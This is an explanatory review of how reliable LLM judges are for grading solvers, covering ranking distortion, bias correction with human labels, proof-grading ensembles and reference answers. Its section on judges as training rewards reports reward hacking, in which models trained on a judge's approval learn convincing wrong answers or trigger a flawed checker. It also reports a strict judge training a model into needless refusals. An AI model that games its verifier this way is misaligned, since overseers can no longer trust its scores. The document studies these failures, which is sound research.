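To find out which errors a judge misses, a developer needs to test it on answers whose correctness is already known. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends using real mistakes by the solver that the judge will grade, because a judge may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones this solver tends to make.

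## What does a weak judge do to scores and rankings?

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank solvers correctly if its mistakes affect them all equally, but often they don't. Depending on how it reaches its verdicts, a weak judge can score the better solver too low or too high.

### A judge that marks by its own answers

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 60 right, and accepts a solver's answer whenever it matches its own. Models A and B both get the same 60 right, but A also gets 10 of the other 40 right and B gets 30.

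Both models match the judge on the 60 questions it gets right. The judge is wrong on the other 40, so a model can match it there only by being wrong too. Model A matches it on 30 of those questions and model B on 10.

| Model | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 60 | 100 |
| Model A | 70 | 90 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 |
| Perfect model | 100 | 60 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge always ranks models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy if every model correctly answers every question that the judge answers correctly.

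Real models don't overlap so neatly, and when a question has more than two options, a solver and a judge may both be wrong but choose different answers. Even so, the distortion is large. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B mark the answers of ten models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ten had led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Llama itself answers 79% of the questions correctly, but the ranking based on its marks was badly out of order.

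The ranking depends more on which questions the judge gets wrong than on how many. When the team used labels that were right only 60% of the time, with the errors chosen at random, the ranking barely changed. In the example above, a judge with 60% accuracy and random errors would on average score model A at 54 and model B at 58. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the order is right. The original judge reverses the order because model B's entire advantage is on questions that judge gets wrong.

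### A judge swayed by coherent reasoning

A judge that follows the solver's reasoning and looks for contradictions produces the opposite distortion. Suppose two models are each correct 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers from each but catches 68% of the first model's errors and only 17% of the second's. *Variation in Verification* reports those two error-catching rates for one judge on a weak and a strong solver; the other numbers are invented. The judge would accept about 67% of the first model's answers and 87% of the second's, even though the two models are equally accurate.

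First model: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 67%

Second model: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.83 = 87%

The second model gets a 20-point lead because its wrong answers are more convincing. Its score is also a poor measure of its accuracy. If these rates stayed the same, the judge would give 83% to a model that got everything wrong and 90% to one that got everything right.

Stronger solvers usually have higher true scores, so a judge like this may often rank them correctly. It is most likely to mislead when a new version of a model writes more coherent solutions without getting more of them right.

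### Why high agreement doesn't protect a ranking

Dorner and colleagues call the difference between the judge's score and the true score the judge bias. It equals the share of all answers that the judge falsely accepts minus the share that it falsely rejects:

judge bias = (1 − error detection rate) × (1 − true score) − (1 − correct acceptance rate) × true score

In the first example, the bias is +20 points for model A and −20 for model B. In the second, it is +7 and +27. If the bias were the same for every model, the scores would be wrong but the ranking would be right.

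Even a judge that is usually right can bias scores enough to reverse a ranking. If a judge is right about 95% of a model's answers, the other 5% could all be false acceptances or all false rejections. A model with a true score of 82 could get 87, while a better model with a true score of 88 gets 83. In general, the judge's accuracy guarantees the right order only if the true scores differ by more than twice its error rate.

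Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human markers on 85.5% of the Olympiad proofs in Grayzel's test. If it agreed that often on every model's proofs, its errors could shift each model's score by up to 14.5 points, so it would be certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores were more than 29 points apart. Leading models often differ by a few points, and to be certain of ranking two models 2 points apart correctly, the judge would have to agree with human markers on more than 99% of each model's proofs. This is the worst case, because false acceptances and false rejections usually cancel out to some extent, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much.

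### Subtracting the bias

A small number of human labels can correct the judge's score. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and it works like this:

1. The judge grades a large number of answers by one model, say 10,000, and passes 87% of them.
2. Human experts mark a random sample of 200 further answers, which the judge also grades. The judge passes 172 of these (86%) and the experts pass 122 (61%).
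3. The difference of 25 points is the estimated judge bias. Subtracting it from 87% gives a corrected score of 62%.

The corrected score is right on average, however bad the judge is. But the judge's bias can differ from model to model, so the experts have to label a new sample for each model. The estimate of the bias is also noisy, because it comes from only 200 answers. With a poor judge, the corrected score can be less precise than a score based on the experts' marks alone.

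A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they track the human labels poorly, and no weight when the two are unrelated. With the best weight, using the verdicts can't make the estimate less precise, though it may not improve precision much.

Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit with a sample efficiency factor. A factor of 1.5 means that 200 human labels plus the judge's verdicts are as good as 300 human labels alone. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge:

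factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth on that model's answers. If *b* is the model's true score, *p* the judge's correct acceptance rate and *a* the share of all answers that the judge accepts, then:

ρ² = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (*p* − *a*)² / (*a*(1 − *a*))

Suppose that a model's true score is 0.90, and that the judge has a correct acceptance rate of 0.90 and an error detection rate of 0.60. The judge accepts 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.85 of the answers, so:

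ρ² = 9 × 0.05² / (0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.18

factor ≤ 1 / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.21

This judge is correct 87% of the time, but combining its verdicts with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate that is at best about as precise as one from 1,210 human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same labels and verdicts unless it also models how the judge's errors depend on the question.

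### Why the judge at best doubles the human labels

The paper's main theorem applies when a model is at least as good at the task as the judge is at judging. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least one half and no higher than the model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is therefore at most 2, however many verdicts the judge gives.

A judge that meets this condition agrees with the truth no more often than one that accepts everything. Its verdicts can still be useful, but there is a limit to how closely they can track the truth. These three judges all meet the condition when grading a model with a true score of 90%:

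| Judge | Correct acceptance rate | Error detection rate | Agreement | Judge bias | Factor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of answers at random | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0 | 1.00 |
| The judge in the worked case | 90% | 60% | 87% | −5 points | 1.21 |
| Catches every error but rejects one correct answer in nine | 89% | 100% | 90% | −10 points | 1.80 |

The judge with the largest bias is the most helpful, and the one with no bias is useless because its verdicts are random. Human labels can remove a bias, but they can't make random verdicts informative.

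The limit is even lower when the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers and the solver correctly answers every question the judge does. If the judge is right more than half the time, the factor can't exceed 1.125. For models A and B, it is about 1.05.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the factor for real models. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The factor was often well below 2, and it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six models. It also stayed below 2 for every pairing on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

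Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it gave to the solver's answer helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for stronger models. None of these experiments covers long mathematical solutions or programs.

The most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as solving, which is why the theorem compares the judge's agreement with the solver's score. That comparison fits a judge that marks multiple-choice questions against its own answers, but it fits less well when a judge can find a flaw in a proof it couldn't have written.

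Only 21% of the Olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify were correct, but GPT-5 classified 92% of them correctly, so the theorem doesn't apply. GPT-5's acceptance and detection rates give a saving factor of up to 2.4. This figure is rough because it combines three solvers and only 42 correct solutions, but the saving could be substantial because expert marking is so slow.

The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the experts label a random sample. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each can help a little. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4 and each of the 57 MMLU subjects was a separate group, the factor exceeded 2 in six subjects.

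### Keeping the judge's error rates within bounds

The theorem covers only unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in return for less noise. Their starting point is that anyone who knew the judge's error rates could work out the true score from its verdicts alone:

true score = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

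In the worked case, this gives (0.85 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.90. But the result is sensitive to errors in the rates. Overestimating the correct acceptance rate by 0.05, as 0.95 instead of 0.90, would lower the estimated score to 0.82. Overestimating the false acceptance rate by 0.10, as 0.50 instead of 0.40, would lower it only to 0.875. So for a solver that is usually right, it is more important to know how often the judge rejects correct answers than how often it accepts wrong ones.

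The method first uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each rate. Suppose the experts mark 200 answers, and the judge accepts 162 of the 180 they find correct and 8 of the 20 they find wrong. The default setting gives roughly 87% to 92% for the correct acceptance rate and 29% to 53% for the false acceptance rate. The method then finds the true score and the two rates that best explain all the human labels and judge verdicts, while keeping each rate within its range.

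Shen and colleagues tested this on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses. The mean squared error of the estimated failure rate was up to about 9% lower than with the best existing corrections, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. Sorting answers by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

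If the ranges are too narrow to include the true rates, more data will not remove the bias. Nobody seems to have tested the method on mathematics or code, where a judge's confidence may be a poor guide to a strong solver's mistakes.

### When the judge supplies the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a higher reward more likely. If an LLM judge supplies the reward, training can make wrong answers more likely when the judge scores them highly.

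Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In one version, the reward came from running three tests on each program. In two others, a judge read the program and predicted whether each test would pass. The team then measured true performance by running the tests on programs for 90 other problems. A score of 1 means that every program passed every test:

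| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Running the tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 30B as judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Qwen3 4B as judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The model trained with the 4B judge peaked early and then got worse, while the reward from the judge kept rising. It still ended well above the untrained model, although some of that gain may come from learning to finish its answers within the length limit. Each result with a judge comes from a single training run, so the exact gap between the two is uncertain.

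Random errors did much less harm. When the team reversed all the test results for a random 20% of the groups of attempts, the average score late in training was within one point of the score with correct rewards, although the data don't rule out a loss of about three points. A random error that rewards a bad program in one round is unlikely to reward it again in the next, whereas a judge that always overlooks the same bug keeps rewarding the model for writing it.

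*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy its ability. In one experiment it describes, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with that checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct one.

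A model can exploit a judge without an obvious trick. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference solution. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 35% to 9%.

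In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's pass rate then rose no faster than true accuracy, which improved by about three points. This is good evidence that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation. Training on the judge's approval also led other judges to accept more of the wrong answers. The share that a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models unanimously accepted rose from 44% to 55%.

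Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. In a related test where the model could reason, it solved about 84% of the problems, and the gap between the judge's score and the true score after training was only 9 points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be largest on problems the model usually fails. Inflation does not always occur; it appeared in three of five training runs with Google's Gemma 3 12B.

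Selecting the answers that a judge prefers can inflate scores even without training. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 contest problems and used its own verdicts to select among them. The share of selected programs it judged correct exceeded the share that passed the tests by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16. The share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

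False rejections can do lasting damage too. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Llama 3.1 8B then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, even though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

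A majority vote of five judges caused almost the same loss, because the judges made similar errors. Yue and Vance didn't test mathematics, but a judge that rejects unusual correct derivations might similarly train a solver to avoid them.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge matters less in practice. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Models trained with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge in each comparison, although some very weak judges did harm. But three frontier models graded the trained models' final answers, and if they missed the same errors as the training judges, the scores would not show the kind of damage that running tests exposed in the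 Python experiment.

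## How much does a stronger or better-instructed judge help?

On Olympiad proofs, replacing a small judge with a frontier model raises balanced accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Better instructions can give the small judge much of that gain, but they require several calls per proof.

### The model or the prompt

Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models as judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models (OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B and 122B). The judges graded model-written proofs from three Olympiad-level collections (IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench) without a reference solution or a marking scheme. For proofs that humans had marked from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

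Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The team considers this gap small, but the weakest judge's average error rate was nearly twice the strongest's (23% against 12%). Almost all the difference between small and frontier models came from false acceptances. The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while false rejection rates differed by 1.1 points.

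The small models were also less self-consistent than frontier models. The share of proofs on which all three verdicts matched was up to 25% lower.

A bad prompt hurt grading more than a small model did. One of the three prompts gave minimal instructions, one included a general marking scale, and the third required a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it made the judge reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent gap. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on research-level lemmas, reports that its step-by-step judge also tended to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

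### Two ways to miss an error

Naik and colleagues found two recurring failures in the small models' false acceptances. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, GPT-OSS-120B restated a solver's invalid combination of inequalities without examining it. In the second, the judge repairs the proof without saying so. When another solver left a case analysis incomplete, the judge invented the missing argument and accepted the result.

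To find out whether the model could detect such errors, the team had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine prompts with the aim that at least one would expose the error in each of 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts that together caught 137 of the 140 errors. One of them makes use of the second failure by telling the judge to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. No single prompt caught all 137, and the strictest, which told the judge to assume that the proof was wrong, correctly identified 108 errors.

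These results suggest that GPT-OSS-120B can find most errors when something directs its attention to them. They overstate this ability, though, because the search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. GPT-5 Mini had located the errors using reference solutions, and the team checked only 15 of its labels by hand. Some prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a single objection out of 12 isn't enough to fail a proof.

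### Twelve calls, eight votes

A second search looked for prompts that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. For example, one specialised prompt checks whether the conditions of every theorem hold, and another checks whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

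On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% and its balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, which was higher than that of both frontier models. The search had used only GPT-OSS-120B, so the benefit carried over to another developer's model. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting accepted only 5% of the flawed proofs but rejected more of the correct ones.

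A little arithmetic shows why voting helps. Suppose that each call accepts a particular flawed proof with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The chance that at least eight of 12 calls accept it is:

P = Σ C(12, *k*) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 8 to 12, ≈ 0.06

The middle column below shows the same calculation for other probabilities. The last column uses a stricter rule, under which a proof fails if it receives a single objection.

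| Chance that one call accepts | Passes with at least 8 of 12 votes | Passes only if all 12 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 44% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 72% | 1% |
| 80% | 93% | 7% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 54% |

Voting amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. It corrects occasional misses, but a flawed proof that fools the judge 80% of the time becomes even more likely to pass. If a judge accepts every flawed proof 40% of the time, only 6% pass the vote. Another judge might have the same 40% average because it never accepts half of the flawed proofs and accepts each of the others 80% of the time, in which case 46% pass.

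A specialised prompt may help the judge notice harder errors that the general prompt misses. Naik and colleagues found that running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than the ensemble of different prompts, even when they chose the best voting threshold afterwards. Repeating one prompt also gave less stable verdicts. If each call has a 70% chance of accepting a proof, the proof will still pass in some runs and fail in others. With varied prompts, some calls nearly always accept a given proof and others nearly always reject it, so the number of accepting votes changes less from run to run. Merging the instructions into one long prompt and calling the judge once worked no better than an ordinary prompt.

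The ensemble still needs broad agreement to reject a proof. If all five general calls accept a flawed proof, at least five of the seven specialised calls have to reject it, so the ensemble will accept the proof if only one or two of the specialised prompts expose its error.

### Rejecting on one objection

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any check finds an error. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. On IMO-GradingBench, up to seven checks raised the share of flawed proofs GPT-5 Mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Majority voting made almost no difference.

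The table shows that rejecting a proof on one objection works best with a judge that rarely reports nonexistent errors. If each call accepts a correct proof 95% of the time, the proof has only a 54% chance of passing all 12 calls. Weaker models in the study rejected more correct proofs.

### Does this break the link with solving?

Naik and colleagues conclude that small models lack suitable instructions rather than mathematical ability. But the small models may be able to solve many of these Olympiad problems, so this doesn't refute the link between solving problems and judging solutions. A better test would use problems they mostly can't solve.

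*AdvancedMathBench* comes close. Eleven models attempted 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and judged 91 proofs of the same problems. A judge got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation was also right. The better solvers caught more errors (a rank correlation of 0.78), but solving was only weakly related to balanced F1 (0.21), because some of the best solvers were too strict:

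| Model | Problems solved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49 |

GPT-5.5 often treated conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Instructions might fix this, because the problem is the standard it applies. GPT-OSS-120B instead missed two-thirds of the errors and solved almost none of the problems here, although it came fairly close to the frontier judges on Olympiad proofs. Nobody seems to have tried the 12-call ensemble on these proofs, so we don't know how much it could help. Most plausibly, a judge's ability to solve the problems limits which errors it can find, and the prompt determines how many of those it does find.

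*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B and two other inexpensive models as judges for proof problems intended for a benchmark. It dropped the plan to include these problems because the judges were either too inaccurate or strongly biased towards certain solvers, which would have skewed the results.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models did far better than earlier models on JudgeBench, but letting a reasoning model think longer improves its judging much less. When *AdvancedMathBench* raised GPT-5.5 from its second-highest reasoning setting to its highest, the share of undergraduate problems it solved rose from 53.3% to 64.5%, while its balanced F1 as a judge stayed at 76.0. When its explanations also had to be correct, its balanced F1 rose from 63.6 to 64.9.

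Naik and colleagues found that more reasoning made every judge more consistent and the open models more accurate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy at its low reasoning setting. Huang and colleagues found that, for the same number of tokens, repeated checks helped GPT-5 Mini more than longer reasoning did.

### Training a judge

Training on expert-marked proofs produced a larger gain. The team behind *AdvancedMathBench* started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model that solves far fewer of the benchmark's problems than GPT-5.5, and tested it on 94 proofs that it had not seen in training. Each row from the third onwards adds one change, except that the reward for explanations replaces the reward for verdicts alone:

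| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs caught | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for correct explanations too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
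| Eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

The extra expert-marked proofs were mostly flawed, and training on them made the judge reject too many proofs. To restore the balance, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, then added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. This step gave the largest single gain.

GPT-5.5 checked each proof only once, so the fairest comparison is its 70.6 against the trained judge's 79.1. The test proofs were new, but the judge may have trained on other proofs of the same problems. The trained judge had also learned the marking standard of the experts who labelled the test, whereas GPT-5.5 had to infer that standard.

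Better scores after training may therefore reflect a better sense of how strict to be rather than a better grasp of mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) draws this conclusion from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that the judge had mainly learned to spot the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications.

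In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models on solutions with planted errors. They measured agreement on marks out of seven using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Without a reference solution, the 27B model's marks were on average 3.4 points too low before training and 0.2 points too high afterwards, but its agreement rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, barely better than chance. The 9B model's agreement hardly changed, going from 0.06 to 0.07. Both models marked without reasoning first, which probably held them back.

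Larger, untrained models did better without a reference, but none scored above 0.53 on a human-marked set of 48 solutions, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Taking the most common of 16 marks helped only a little. The team had set the models to give nearly the same output each time, so the extra marks added little information.

Even a trained judge may need many calls. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a judge on expert scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 meant the proof was sound overall but had minor errors or omitted details. According to Huang and colleagues, the system built around this judge checks each candidate proof 64 times, and a single IMO-level problem can take thousands of calls.

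### Panels and debates

A panel uses several models instead of calling one judge repeatedly, but the models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the panel was 72.0% accurate on one set of language-inference questions, against 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which member is best, but a set of labelled answers is enough to find out.

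In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when their order was swapped, using questions from several subjects, including mathematics. A panel of three weaker models was 13% less inconsistent than its best member when the answers came from models of very different ability, but only 4% less when one model had written all of them. Having one judge write down its criteria for each question and apply them to every pair of answers reduced inconsistency by 16%.

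Debate between copies of a model often made its verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3-4B, the share of inconsistent verdicts rose from 13% to 33% on the easier pairs and from 39% to 65% on the harder ones. All of these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that made the same mistake every time would still get a perfect score.

### One judge for each kind of error

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the work by type of error instead. Their benchmark, IneqMath, asks for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. One judge compares the final answer with the known one, and four others each look for a flaw that was common in early tests:

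- **Toy cases:** the solution tries a few numbers, such as *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, and concludes that the inequality always holds.
- **Logical gaps:** the solution skips a step or asserts a bound without deriving it.
- **Approximations:** the solution replaces an exact value such as √2 with 1.414 where this affects the argument.
- **Calculations:** the judge turns the arithmetic into Python code, and a computer runs it.

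A solution passes only if all five judges accept it. On 80 hand-labelled solutions, the judges' average F1 score was 0.93, while a single judge looking for everything at once agreed poorly with the human labels. The merged prompt in the study by Naik and colleagues also failed, and judges of coding agents also lost accuracy when they checked several requirements in one call.

The 0.93 is an average over five separate decisions, so it isn't the accuracy of the final verdict. It includes a perfect score for comparing answers, the easiest task. The calculation judge did worst, with an F1 of 0.80 and the right verdict on only 71% of solutions. Specialised judges also depend on someone knowing which errors to expect, and a stronger solver may make different ones.

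### Changing strictness from the inside

The approaches so far change what the judge reads or how it was trained. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, instead change the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each piece of text. They ran a judge 16 times on the same flawed solutions and kept the solutions whose error it sometimes caught and sometimes missed. They then recorded the hidden state at the paragraph break just before the judge discussed the faulty step:

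strictness direction = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a false acceptance

Adding a multiple of this direction at each paragraph break makes the judge stricter. A second direction, built the same way from correct solutions, makes it more lenient. With Qwen3-8B on competition problems, the first reduced missed errors by up to 33% and the second reduced false rejections by up to 57%.

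Each direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other when applied to every solution. The team therefore trained a small network to predict from the hidden states whether a solution was correct. The judge becomes stricter if the network predicts that the solution is probably wrong, and more lenient if it predicts that the solution is probably right.

They tested this on Hard2Verify with FARE-20B, a version of GPT-OSS-20B that some of the same researchers had trained to judge. With steering, the judge located the first error in 59 of the 158 flawed solutions, up from 45, and accepted 34 of the 42 correct ones, up from 32. Its balanced F1 rose from 41.5 to 51.1. A majority vote of eight runs reached 42.7 and used about six times as much compute as steering.

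Judges seem able to find some of the errors they miss, since some flawed solutions pass in one run and fail in another, and a small adjustment inside the model can change the verdict. Steering the judge this way requires access to its internals, and some of the improvement may come from the added network, which is effectively a second judge. Using a stronger model helps more. GPT-5 located the first error in 63% of the same flawed solutions, compared with 37% for the steered judge.

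### When there is no stronger judge

A developer can use a stronger judge only when the solver is not the strongest model available. The strongest solver has to be graded by itself or by a weaker model, and judges do worst on convincing mistakes and on mistakes they would make themselves. Most of the tests above are easier than grading the strongest solver. The proofs in IMO-GradingBench, for instance, predate GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

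The best evidence on research-level lemmas comes from 44 proofs in *LemmaBench* that an LLM judge had accepted. Expert mathematicians confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on the model, so about a sixth to a third of the accepted proofs were wrong. The samples were small, with 10 to 20 proofs per model.

It also becomes harder to tell whether a judge is improving. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases from IMO-GradingBench in which their method had rejected a proof that the human markers considered correct. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, eight of the ten rejected proofs contained a critical error that the markers had missed. With GPT-5, nine of 20 did, and another nine had minor errors. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. These shares may be too favourable because the team was reviewing disputes about its own method. Still, errors in human labels probably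 make the strongest judges look worse than they are.

The team then used GPT-5 to label a new set of university-level proofs for testing weaker judges. Any error that GPT-5 missed is absent from these labels, so a better judge that found it would be marked wrong.

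## How much does a reference answer help?

Including the correct answer in the prompt can help a judge more than using a better model or better instructions, as long as the problem has a single, known answer. The judge then only has to compare two answers, as in the cosine example, instead of solving the problem.

The formula from *Competence, Not Accuracy* gives a rough idea of what this is worth. With a reference, the share of questions that the judge can solve no longer matters, and *r*, the share of references that are right, takes its place:

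balanced accuracy ≈ (1 + *r*) / 2

A judge that solves 30% of the questions would score 65% on its own, and 99% with references that are right 98% of the time. These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake when comparing the two answers, which is too optimistic. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested a judge with the correct answers in its prompt, and it still got 7% of its verdicts wrong.

A reference probably helps less with proofs. It shows the judge one complete argument and where the difficulty lies, but the judge still has to check every step of a solution that may take a different approach.

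### GPT-4 as its own reference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded elementary mathematics questions that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. They tried three prompts on ten mathematics questions, each with one answer by LLaMA-13B and one by Vicuna-13B, both weak models. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments per prompt. They counted a judgment as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

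| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then grade | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the references itself in a separate call, so they contained nothing it couldn't work out on its own. The gain must have come from solving the problem before seeing anyone else's attempt. Under the second prompt, GPT-4 also solved the problem, but with the two candidate answers in view, and it often made exactly the same mistake as they did.

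With so few judgments, the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance. The drop from 14 is more convincing. But this method can't help with problems that are too hard for the judge, because the judge has to solve a problem to write its own reference.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens on those problems. Six models each answered 160 new questions on business and finance and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers and failed it if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

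Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. Because the same models had also answered the questions, the team could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human markers when the judge graded one answer at a time:

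| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Judge was right: own | Judge was right: human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Judge was wrong: own | Judge was wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
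| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges' agreement with the markers was little better than chance on questions the judges had themselves got wrong. A human reference raised every judge's agreement to at least 0.56. The judges, questions and answers were the same in both conditions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reference.

Comparing kappa between the two halves of the table is less reliable, because kappa falls when nearly all the answers being judged are right. That was probably the case for the questions GPT-4o could answer, and it may explain why GPT-4o's kappa with a human reference was higher on the questions it couldn't answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). Its F1 scores in the two halves were almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.86.

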